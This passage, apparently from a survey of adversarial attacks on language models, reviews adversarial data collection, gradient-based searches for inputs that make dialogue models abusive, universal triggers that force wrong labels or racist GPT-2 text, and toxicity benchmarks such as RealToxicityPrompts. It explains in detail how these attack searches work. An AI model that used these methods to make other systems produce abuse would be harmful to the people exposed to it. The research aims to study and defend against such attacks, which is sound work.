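Researchers also tested whether adversarial data are good for training. Bartolo and colleagues had found that models trained on them did about as well on ordinary questions as models trained on SQuAD, though results worsened when the questions were written against a stronger model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a better-controlled test in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions against BERT, against a similar model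 called ELECTRA, or with no model. All three groups saw the same passages and received the same base pay, and the first two earned a bonus for each question that misled the model.

The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on equal numbers of questions from the BERT group and the group with no model. From the BERT group, the researchers used either a random selection of questions or only those that had misled BERT.

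| Test set | Questions that misled BERT | Random questions from the BERT group | Questions written with no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI*, against RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| Natural Questions | 41.6% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| SearchQA | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |

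Training on adversarial questions helped on *Beat the AI* and DROP, whose writers had also tried to beat a model, and usually hurt on other datasets. The pattern was clearer with BERT, which did significantly better on nine of twelve outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions. Training only on the questions that had misled BERT usually gave worse results than training on a random sample of the adversarial questions. This counts against the idea that the questions a model gets wrong are the most valuable training examples.

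The mix of questions may explain this. Workers who had no model to beat wrote 148 questions beginning with "when", compared with 50 in an equally large sample of questions that misled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus learned to ask about something else. A model trained on their questions was therefore given fewer examples of a very common kind of question.

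### The defenders' reply and later work

Kaushik had also worked on Dynabench, and Kiela on both papers, so this was partly a dispute among colleagues. Kiela and colleagues had already accepted that adversarial collection could produce unnatural data. They proposed several remedies:

- Train and test on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary data.
- Have people attack several different models at once, so that the data do not depend on one model's weaknesses.
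- Ask writers to edit real sentences instead of inventing them. In the sentiment task, this gave more varied language.
- Keep the tests from earlier rounds, so that a new model cannot regain old faults unnoticed.

The randomised study only partly supports the first remedy. Kaushik and colleagues added random questions from the BERT group to an existing dataset. RoBERTa trained on this mixture still scored 6.3 points higher on DROP than when the added questions were ordinary ones. Its deficit on NewsQA shrank from 4.5 points to 2.6, but its deficit on SQuAD stayed at about one point. Using several models reduces the dependence on any one of them, but the questions that all of them answer correctly are still left out.

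The study also covered only one round, but the method's supporters expected gains to build up over many. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) therefore proposed comparing adversarial and ordinary collection over many small rounds on the same passages. More rounds cost more money. Each checked example cost about $0.50 for SNLI and $1.00 for *Adversarial NLI*, and Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise as models became harder to fool. They argued that the expense could be worthwhile if adversarial benchmarks lasted longer.

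Dynabench's developers kept extending it. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service that ran submitted models directly and recorded their speed, memory use and robustness as well as their accuracy. *Dynatask* (2022) provided tools for setting up new tasks on the site. Work on quiz questions also continued with *A novel interface for adversarial trivia question-writing* (2024), whose author was mentored by Jordan Boyd-Graber, who co-wrote *Trick Me If You Can*.

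These designs work best when a computer can immediately check whether an answer is wrong, as it can with a label or a marked phrase. Nie and colleagues were unsure how to apply their loop to models that generate text, and Kiela and colleagues suggested using multiple-choice answers or asking the writer whether the output was good enough. Most language models now answer in free text, so this problem affects far more systems than it did in 2021.

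## Universal triggers and searches for a chosen output

An attacker can choose what a text-generating model should say and then search for an input that produces those words. Attacks on classifiers usually needed only a wrong label, and the HotFlip attacks on translation targeted single words. He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, targeted whole sentences. They asked whether any input could make a dialogue model, even one trained only on friendly conversations, insult or threaten its user. They did not require the input to resemble a real one, because a support agent should not abuse a user whatever the user types.

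### Searching for abusive replies

He and Glass trained recurrent networks to read one sentence and write a reply. The training dialogue came from technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, the Switchboard telephone conversations, and film subtitles. Speakers in the first two are mostly friendly, while the subtitles contain many insults and threats. The researchers wrote 200 malicious replies as targets, such as "shut up" and "i order you", and extended the list to 1,000 by adding openings such as "oh" and "well".

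Their first attempt copied the method used on images. They let the input embeddings take any value and adjusted them with gradients until the model gave the target reply. On the Ubuntu model, this produced 95% of a list of ordinary replies and 7.2% of the malicious ones, but the resulting embeddings did not correspond to any words. They then adjusted one-hot vectors instead, with a penalty that pushed each vector towards a single 1, and rounded the result to real words. After rounding, the attack failed on every target, including the ordinary replies, because small rounding errors built up as the network processed the sentence.

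A search that only ever tried real words worked much better. It looked for the input x with the lowest loss for a target reply y of m words:

L(x; y) = −(1/m) Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + λR(x)

The first term is low when the model gives each word of the target a high probability, and R(x) is low when a separate language model gives the input a high probability. He and Glass set λ to 1 when they wanted inputs that a user might type and to 0 when they allowed any input.

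The program works through the input one position at a time. It uses gradients to shortlist 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 or 30,000, runs the model with each of them, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It repeats this until a full pass brings no improvement. GCG later used a similar two-step search.

Chatbot software can pick the most probable word at every step, which is called greedy decoding, or draw words at random according to their probabilities. For greedy decoding, He and Glass counted a success only if the model wrote exactly the target sentence. For random drawing, they used two tests. In the average test, the target's average log-probability per word had to exceed the average the model gave to real replies, and in the stricter test, every word of the target had to exceed that average. The table shows the share of malicious targets that succeeded, for models that could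 look back at individual input words while writing.

| Training data | Greedy decoding, any input | Average test, plausible input | Every-word test, plausible input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 0% | 49.2% | 10.2% |
| Switchboard | 0% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Film subtitles | 6.6% | 60.8% | 9.8% |

The zero result for greedy decoding on Ubuntu is fairly strong evidence, because the same search found inputs for 82.8% of the ordinary replies the model was known to give. In a toy task with six-character inputs, He and Glass also tried all 1.3 billion possibilities, and greedy decoding never produced any of 500 malicious strings.

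The percentages for random drawing show that the Ubuntu model did not assign abuse a lower probability than normal replies, but they do not show that users would often see abuse. The model gave the words of real replies a typical probability of about 1 in 51, so a four-word threat that only just reached this level would come up about once in 340 million draws, counting the marker that ends the reply. Any particular ordinary reply of the same length and average probability would be just as rare.

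One of the successful targets on Ubuntu was "i will kill you". Ubuntu users often write about "killing" a program that has stopped responding, so it makes sense that the model gave those words a high probability. More than 70% of the targets that passed the every-word test on Ubuntu did not appear in the training text. He and Glass concluded that training had taught the model what to say without teaching it what to avoid. A follow-up by He (2019), *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, found inputs that produced malicious replies and trained the model to make those replies less likely, which significantly reduced the attack's success rate.

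### How the search for a universal trigger works

He and Glass had to run a new search for every target, and each input they found was a complete message. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a few tokens that would produce a chosen result when added to any input. An attacker needs the model's parameters only during the search. Afterwards, anyone can paste the trigger into a text, and it may also work on other models.

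The search minimises the average loss over a whole set of inputs:

minimise over t_adv: E_{t∼T} [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

Here t_adv is the trigger, t is an input from the dataset T, f is the model, and ỹ is the output the attacker wants. E is the average over inputs, which the program estimates from small batches.

1. **Start.** The attacker picks a length and fills the trigger with a neutral word, for example "the the the".
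2. **Compute gradients.** The program adds the trigger to every text in a batch and calculates the average gradient of the loss for each trigger token's embedding.
3. **Rank replacements.** For each position, it estimates how much every token in the vocabulary would change the loss.
4. **Test the best ones.** It runs the model with the top-ranked tokens, between 20 and 100 depending on the task, and keeps those with the lowest actual loss on the batch.
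5. **Repeat.** It moves to the next position, and then goes through the trigger again with new batches.

The estimate in step 3 is HotFlip's, applied to embeddings and averaged over the batch. If eᵢ is the embedding of the current token and e′ that of a replacement, then

estimated change in loss = (e′ − eᵢ) · ∇L

Suppose that each embedding has only two numbers and the batch has two texts. At the current token, "the", the gradient is (0.9, −0.6) for the first text and (−0.5, −1.4) for the second, so the average is (0.2, −1.0).

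| Replacement | e′ − eᵢ | First text | Second text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outside | (−1.0, 0.1) | −0.96 | +0.36 | −0.30 |
| nobody | (−0.2, 0.6) | −0.54 | −0.74 | −0.64 |
| talented | (0.5, −0.3) | +0.63 | +0.17 | +0.40 |

"Outside" would be the best choice for attacking the first text alone, but it makes the target less likely on the second. "Nobody" makes the target more likely on both, so it ranks first.

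Testing more candidates in step 4 greatly improved the triggers. Beam search made little difference for classifiers but helped considerably with question answering, where Wallace and colleagues kept five partial triggers at a time.

### Results on reviews and sentence pairs

For the sentiment attack on SST, Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words from the triggers, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review might change its meaning. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered a recurrent network's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered it from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further. On positive reviews, it was 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

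On SNLI, adding one word was enough to cause errors. Wallace and colleagues chose the word using gradients from two models, ESIM and DA, and put it in front of the second sentence of each pair. They left a third model out of the search, a version of DA that used ELMo, which computes a word's embedding from the whole sentence. The table gives accuracy on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, and its last column gives the mean of the three models.

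| Word added | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% | 89.94% |
| nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% | 0.23% |
| championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% | 0.55% |
| sad | 1.51% | 0.50% | 0.71% | 0.91% |

The paper's best-known result, a fall in accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%, matches the mean for the trigger "championship". The triggers transferred almost perfectly to the model left out of the search. They also worked well on neutral pairs, but on contradictions they lowered accuracy by an average of only 8 to 19 points, depending on the model.

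These errors are less clear-cut than they look. Adding "nobody" before "a man is outside" could be read as a clumsy denial, and DA labelled 99.43% of the pairs altered this way as contradictions. "Championship" adds a detail that the first sentence does not support, and DA labelled 98.40% of those pairs as neutral. Wallace and colleagues did not report how people would label the altered pairs.

### Forcing an answer on SQuAD

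For question answering, Wallace and colleagues wanted the model to select a false answer they had chosen, whatever the passage was about. They chose one for each type of question: a phrase about killing Americans for "why", "donald trump" for "who", "january 2014" for "when" and "new york" for "where". The program kept this phrase fixed, searched for words to put around it, and added the result to the start of every passage. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer matched the chosen phrase exactly.

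The table compares the phrase alone with the full trigger on BiDAF, the model under attack. The last column shows results for a BiDAF model with ELMo embeddings, after the researchers removed some words from the triggers.

| Question | Number of questions | Phrase alone, BiDAF | Full trigger, BiDAF | Shortened trigger, ELMo model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6% | 31.6% | 72.9% |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8% | 48.3% | 9.5% |
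| When | 713 | 28.6% | 44.0% | 42.8% |
| Where | 478 | 16.9% | 46.7% | 51.3% |

The 72% success rate for "why" questions in the paper's summary comes from the ELMo model, not the model the trigger was built for. The full trigger succeeded on 49.7% of "why" questions on the ELMo model. Wallace and colleagues reached 72.9% by querying that model as they deleted words from the trigger and keeping the best version, which an attacker without access to the model could not have done. "Why" questions were also the smallest group, and the results for "who" questions show that the triggers transferred unevenly.

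The words around the phrase also worked with other false answers. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles", without running a new search, raised the success rate on BiDAF from 46.7% to 49.2%.

### Racist text from GPT-2

GPT-2 is a base language model that OpenAI released in 2019. An attacker cannot expect such a model to write one fixed sentence after every possible input, because it tries to continue whatever the user wrote. Wallace and colleagues therefore aimed for a kind of content, racist text, and minimised

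E_{y∼Y, t∼T} Σ log(1 − p(yᵢ | t_adv, t, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

where Y is a set of racist texts, T a set of user inputs, and p the probability of each token of a racist text. The loss falls as p rises, but not evenly. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers it by only 0.01, while raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers it by 1.61. The usual loss, −log p, would fall by 0.69 in the first case and 0.59 in the second. The formula thus gives little weight to words that the model would hardly ever write, which suits an attacker who does not need exact wording.

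The researchers wrote thirty racist statements, averaging ten words each, which were enough for the search. Leaving out the user inputs simplified the search and gave similar results. The search returned a nonsensical six-token trigger that ends with a word for Black people.

Wallace and colleagues drew 100 texts from the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, using the trigger as the whole prompt. They judged 63 to be explicitly racist. The texts included claims that whole ethnic groups were evil or stupid, and threats of violence. The same trigger produced explicitly racist text in 58 of 100 samples from a version with 345 million parameters, which wrote more fluently. With only 100 samples from each, the five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

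When the last word of the trigger was the whole prompt, only 2 of 100 texts were explicitly racist, so that word alone does not explain the result. Replacing that word in the trigger with the name of another ethnic group still led to offensive text.

The samples came from the trigger alone, so they do not measure how often it works in front of a user's own text. The paper gives only examples of that use. The researchers labelled the samples themselves and acknowledged that such judgments are subjective. Their four categories for the smaller model also add up to 110%, so either at least one figure is wrong or some texts received two labels. Neither problem much affects the contrast between 63% and 2%. However, GPT-2 was not trained to refuse, and base models also produce toxic text after ordinary, unoptimised prompts.

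### Why the triggers worked

Wallace and colleagues suspected that the SNLI triggers exploited artefacts, accidental patterns in how people had written the dataset. To find them, they measured how strongly each word goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

PMI is zero when a word appears with a label exactly as often as chance would predict. To use invented figures, if a third of all pairs were contradictions but 90% of the pairs containing "nobody" were, the word's PMI for that label would be log(0.9 / 0.333), or about 1. In SNLI, "nobody" has the highest PMI of any word for contradiction, and most of the other triggers for contradiction and neutral rank in the top few per cent for their labels.

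They then skipped the search and used high-PMI words directly. Adding "no" lowered DA's accuracy on entailed pairs to 2.26%, and adding "tv" lowered it to 1.45%. So someone with the dataset but no access to the model could have found triggers nearly as good by counting words. Triggers worked less well on contradictions, probably because models tend to answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot add the right shared words to every pair.

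Artefacts explain the triggers less well on SQuAD. The trigger for "why" questions contains "because", the word most strongly associated with the text just before answers to those questions. But the trigger for "who" questions contains "how", which never occurs within four words before a real answer to a "who" question. Triggers made from high-PMI words did only slightly better than the false answer alone.

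A second experiment gave a better explanation. Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, such as "when?" for "when was the battle?". BiDAF then chose the false answer for every "who", "when" and "where" question and for 96% of "why" questions. The trigger makes the phrase look like the best answer of the right type, and the rest of the question only sometimes prevents this error. Shuffling the words around the phrase cut the average success rate on "why" questions from 31.6% to 1.7%, but on "who" questions it fell only from 34.4% to 27.8% for a trigger built with two copies of BiDAF.

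### Triggers that read like English

A simple filter could catch the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" because its words are rare. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* that these words occur an average of 14 times each in the SST data, compared with 6,700 for words in normal reviews.

Their search uses a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase, instead of choosing words one by one. It changes the numbers in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. If a step moves the list more than a set distance from its starting point, the program pulls it back, because numbers unlike those used in training tend to produce bad English. The program repeats this from 256 starting points and picks a phrase that combines low classifier accuracy with high probability under GPT-2.

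The table compares eight-word triggers from this method with those from the original search, given the same vocabulary.

| Test texts | No trigger | Natural trigger | Original search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, positive | 89.00% | 26.95% | 15.51% |
| SST, negative | 82.57% | 8.55% | 2.85% |
| SNLI, entailment | 89.76% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.52% | 3.26% | 0.00% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 79.83% | 26.78% | 23.02% |

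The trigger for positive reviews was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". Crowdworkers judged 44.27% of texts with natural triggers to be naturally written, compared with 22.84% of texts with triggers from the original search and 83.11% of unaltered texts.

Fluent triggers are more likely to change the meaning of the text they are added to. For neutral SNLI pairs, the trigger was "the man drowned in hospital and died in". Putting this in front of a sentence adds a claim about a death, so the original label may no longer be right. Accuracy was 0% on entailed pairs, whose trigger mentions women taking a photo "last month", but most of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible. Song and colleagues asked people whether the texts sounded natural but not which labels were correct.

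*Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (2020) tested universal triggers on models that check whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Of the 18 strongest triggers, eight were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody", which can reverse a claim's meaning. Strong triggers were harder to find when the search also had to preserve that meaning.

A recent student replication had the same problem. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reran the original search on SST, apparently with sentiment words allowed, and found the trigger "sucks lifeless lifeless". It lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%, but many readers would also call a review negative if it began that way. Picking words at random and testing them on the model worked nearly as well, lowering accuracy to 11.3%. On entailed SNLI pairs, the random method found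 "sisters", which lowered accuracy to 0.6%.

Arockiaraj and colleagues also repeatedly trained the sentiment model on new triggers. This raised its accuracy on negative reviews under attack from 3.0% to 48.8% without lowering its accuracy on unaltered text. They report similar results on all the original tasks but give no figures for GPT-2, so their work does not verify the racist outputs.

### The same search used to write prompts

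A string of tokens added to every input can steer a model towards right answers as well as wrong ones. Researchers were already looking for better prompts to find out what language models know. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) asked models to fill gaps such as "Obama is a _ by profession". A model may fail on this wording but succeed on "Obama worked as a _", so a test with one prompt gives only a lower bound on its knowledge. The researchers raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 31.1% to 39.6% by collecting and paraphrasing prompts.

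*AutoPrompt* (2020) replaced the hand-written wording in prompts with trigger tokens. Each prompt contains the input, the trigger tokens and a gap, and the words that the model puts in the gap stand for the possible labels. The program uses gradients to rank replacement tokens, as in the universal trigger attack, but looks for tokens that make the correct label more likely. It tests the top candidates on a separate batch of examples and keeps the best one for the next round. The experiments used BERT and RoBERTa on sentiment, natural language inference, factual questions and relations between named entities. The model's parameters stay fixed, so any gain comes from a better prompt.

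### Searching for a distribution of texts

Earlier, He and Glass had tried searching among continuous numbers and rounding to words at the end, but this failed. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) introduced GBDA, a method that made such a search work. GBDA adjusts the probabilities of many possible texts at once, then samples texts from those probabilities. It attacks one input at a time, so it does not produce a universal trigger.

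For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V, the attacker keeps a table Θ with n rows and V columns. Each row holds a score for every token that could stand in that position. To get gradients, the program adds random noise g to the scores and converts each row into numbers that add up to 1:

π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T)

This is the Gumbel-softmax, named after the distribution of the noise. The temperature T controls how close a row is to a one-hot vector. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2.1, 1.9 and 0.3 after the noise is added. With T = 1 the row becomes 0.50, 0.41 and 0.08, a blend that matches no real token. With T = 0.1 it becomes 0.88, 0.12 and almost 0, which is much closer to the first token. The noise changes each time, so the second token sometimes has the highest score, and the search tests that token too.

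*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) sets out the loss that GBDA minimises:

L(Θ) = E[ℓ(π̃, y; h)] + λ_lm · NLL(π̃) + λ_sim · ρ(x, π̃)

The first term rewards fooling the target model h on a text whose correct label is y. The second penalises text that a language model finds improbable, and the third penalises a change of meaning from the original text x. The word-swap attacks used such constraints as filters to accept or reject each candidate. Here the constraints are differentiable, so the search can trade a little fluency for a stronger attack. The attacker can also draw texts from the finished table and try them on another model without access to that model's parameters.

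In one example, GBDA altered a news item about Turkey's progress towards joining the European Union. With the fluency term, the altered text mentions "accession talks with Barcelona", and the classifier labels it "Business" with 100% confidence. Without that term, the text contains fragments such as "accessrage negotiations". Even the fluent version is factually wrong, though its topic has hardly changed.

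The table is wasteful, since a text of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 need 1.5 million scores even if changing three tokens would be enough. GBDA can also only replace tokens and is not easy to extend to other kinds of edit. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) applied the same technique to fragments of words, with limits on length and on how different the altered word looks.

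## Toxic text from ordinary prompts

A language model can write abuse even when nobody has searched for an input that produces it. To measure how often this happens, researchers give a model ordinary text, let it write many continuations, and count the harmful ones. Sheng, Chang and colleagues used this method in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019) to compare what models write about different groups of people.

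"The Woman Worked as a Babysitter" (2019) used five sentence openings about occupations, such as "XYZ worked as", and five about respect, such as "XYZ was known for". XYZ stood for a woman, a man, or a Black, White, gay or straight person. A medium-sized GPT-2 continued "The man worked as" with "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart" and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute".

Software that measures sentiment misses some of these differences. Two popular tools rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. Sheng and colleagues therefore defined "regard", a measure of whether a sentence makes readers think well or badly of the group. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard. Annotators rated 360 continuations on both measures without seeing which group each was about. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.95 for openings about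 respect but only 0.70 for those about occupations.

The researchers then trained BERT on 212 of these sentences to rate regard, and used it to rate 500 continuations from the smallest GPT-2 for each combination of group and kind of opening. Black and gay people received more negative continuations than White and straight people with both kinds of opening. Men received more negative continuations than women with the respect openings, but the reverse was true with the occupation openings. The size of these gaps is uncertain, because the classifier misrated one sentence in five on a test set of only 30.

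### How RealToxicityPrompts measures toxicity

Ten openings cover very little of what people write, so *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used about 100,000 openings from web pages. The pages came from the OpenWebText Corpus, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data that contains pages linked from Reddit.

*RealToxicityPrompts* scored sentences for toxicity with Perspective API and sampled 25,000 from each quarter of the 0-to-1 scale. It then cut each sentence in half, kept the first half as the prompt, and scored that half separately. This gave 21,744 toxic prompts, with scores of at least 0.5, and 77,272 non-toxic ones. The prompts averaged about 12 tokens.

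Gehman and colleagues oversampled toxic sentences because they are rare online, so the non-toxic prompts are riskier than random openings from the web. Half of the sampled sentences were toxic as a whole, but only about a fifth of the prompts were. At least a third of the non-toxic prompts must therefore come from sentences that became toxic in the part their human authors wrote after the prompt.

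For each prompt, a model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API scored them without the prompt. If sᵢⱼ is the score of continuation j for prompt i, and N is the number of prompts, the two metrics are:

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

toxicity probability = share of prompts for which maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5

The first metric averages the worst score for each prompt. The second counts how many prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Here is an invented case with three prompts and four continuations each:

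| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest score | At least one toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | yes |
| B | 0.03, 0.12, 0.20, 0.07 | 0.20 | no |
| C | 0.55, 0.91, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.91 | yes |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.20 + 0.91) / 3 = 0.58, and the toxicity probability is 2/3, or 0.67, although only three of the twelve continuations are toxic. Both metrics rise with the number of continuations per prompt, so they can only be compared between studies that sampled the same number.

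### Results for five models

Gehman and colleagues tested base language models from OpenAI, as well as CTRL, a model that takes a marker that sets the kind of text it writes. They ran CTRL once with its marker for web links and once with the one for Wikipedia.

| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
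|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, web links | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

About half of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. GPT-3 did no better than GPT-2, although it had more than a thousand times as many parameters. The models also wrote toxic text with no prompt. For every model, the expected maximum toxicity score across 100 unprompted samples was above 0.5.

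GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 means that about 48% of non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, not that about half of all continuations were toxic. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a rate of 2.6% per continuation would produce this figure, since 1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁵ is about 0.48. The real average must be higher, because some prompts are riskier than others and a prompt with several toxic continuations counts only once.

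Sampling of this kind estimates a model's typical behaviour on a given collection of prompts, but it understates what a determined attacker could achieve, because an attacker can pick the worst prompts and reuse them. In this dataset, 1,225 prompts led to at least one continuation with a score of 0.9 or more from each of the five models. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, while others ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". Nobody had optimised these prompts, and an attacker who searches for better ones can do more damage, as Wallace and colleagues did with the trigger that made most of the same model's samples racist.

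### Remedies tested on GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues tried five ways to make GPT-2 less toxic:

- **Further training** on non-toxic web documents.
- **Labelled training**, in which each document began with a marker for toxic or non-toxic. The prompts then began with the non-toxic marker.
- **Vocabulary shifting**, which raised the probability of tokens that were more common in non-toxic text.
- **A word filter**, which gave every word on a list of slurs and swearwords a probability of zero.
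- **PPLM** (Plug and Play Language Models), which steers the model as it writes. A small classifier reads the numbers inside GPT-2 and estimates toxicity, and the program uses the classifier's gradient to adjust those numbers before choosing each token.

The table shows the toxicity probability after each remedy.

| Remedy | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.48 |
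| Further training | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Labelled training | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Word filter | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| PPLM | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The word filter helped little, since a sentence can be toxic without containing any listed word. PPLM had the lowest scores, but it took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt, on a tenth of the prompts. With 25 continuations, its score of 0.17 could have been as high as 0.37, so it is unclear whether PPLM or further training worked better.

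### What the training data contained

Because further training had succeeded, Gehman and colleagues examined GPT-2's original training text. They found that 4.3% of the documents in OpenAI's own corpus were toxic, compared with 2.1% in the open imitation of it, even though OpenAI had excluded some offensive Reddit communities. Each corpus holds about 8 million documents, so OpenAI's contained roughly 340,000 toxic ones.

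Only the open corpus came with web addresses, but at least 2.3 million of its documents also appeared in GPT-2's training data. The researchers traced these and found that at least 40,000 had been shared on The_Donald, a community that Reddit had restricted, and 4,000 on WhiteRights, which it had banned. Of the overlapping documents from news sites with a reliability rating, at least 12% came from sites rated low or mixed.

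Further training on toxic documents raised GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.77, which is direct evidence that training text affects toxicity. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus in which only 0.6% of documents were toxic. Without a prompt, its toxicity probability was 0.16, about half of GPT-2's 0.33. With non-toxic prompts, it was 0.44, close to GPT-2's 0.48. Cleaner data therefore helped much less with these prompts than without a prompt.

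### Automatic scores and human judgement

All these results depend on Perspective API, which Jigsaw trained on comments written by people. Gehman and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-2's texts by hand and agreed with the API's labels on 80% of them. They also warned that such tools tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or uses African-American English.

Welbl and colleagues showed that this error matters more as models improve. They trained a new model on only the least toxic 22% of documents in C4. They also filtered the model's output by drawing up to four continuations and using a separate classifier to pick a safe one. With non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability fell from 0.44 to 0.17 with filtered training data, to 0.05 with filtered output, and to 0.01 with both.

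People agreed that the remedies worked on average. But when Welbl and colleagues showed annotators the remaining continuations with toxicity scores above 0.75, the annotators judged most of those from the strongly filtered models harmless. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 after the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

When a model rarely produces toxic text, most of the texts that a classifier flags can be harmless. Suppose that a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of a model's 1,000 continuations are toxic, the classifier flags 90 toxic texts and 18 harmless ones. If only 5 are toxic, it flags 4 or 5 toxic texts and about 20 harmless ones. Any further fall in the measured toxicity rate may then come from the model avoiding harmless topics that the classifier tends to flag.

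Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text about and by minorities. With the strictest training filter, the 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted C4 text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The loss rose more for Wikipedia sentences about actresses than about actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English.

Automatic scores were also misleading about dialect. With tweets as prompts, the filtered model's toxicity probability was 0.22 for African-American English and 0.14 for White-aligned English. Human annotators found similarly low toxicity in both, although they rated only 100 continuations for each.

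Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same kind of damage in GPT-2. Detoxifying GPT-2 with PPLM multiplied its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minority identities. Crowdworkers also found that detoxified models wrote worse continuations of tweets in African-American English, often because they changed the subject.

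Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the data used to train the toxicity classifiers. Annotators who do not know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments name the minority they attack. The classifiers therefore learn to treat the dialect and the names of groups as signs of toxicity. Better labels might reduce the harm done by detoxification, so the trade-off may not be permanent.

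### How changes to Perspective API altered old results

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API from time to time without announcing every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts data in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (their paper gives 49%).

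Some of the original scores were wrong. "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" scored 0.87 in 2020 but 0.01 after the update. A prompt about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The updated version also flagged some crude language that the old one had missed, but only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic.

These changes affected comparisons between models. HELM, a large benchmark from Stanford, had scored 37 models at different times using prompts from this dataset. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved continuations, 24 models changed rank on the main toxicity measure. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, where first is least toxic. Rescoring the same text from a detoxification method published only months earlier lowered its expected maximum toxicity from 0.332 to 0.236. Anyone who compared a new method's fresh scores with an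 older method's published ones could therefore have mistaken the effect of an update for a real improvement.

Researchers can correct this by scoring all the texts again on the same day, but only while the service exists. Hartmann and colleagues point out that its closure at the end of 2026 will make the old benchmarks impossible to reproduce. They have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These will help researchers study the tool's errors, but researchers can't use them to score a new model's continuations.

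### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

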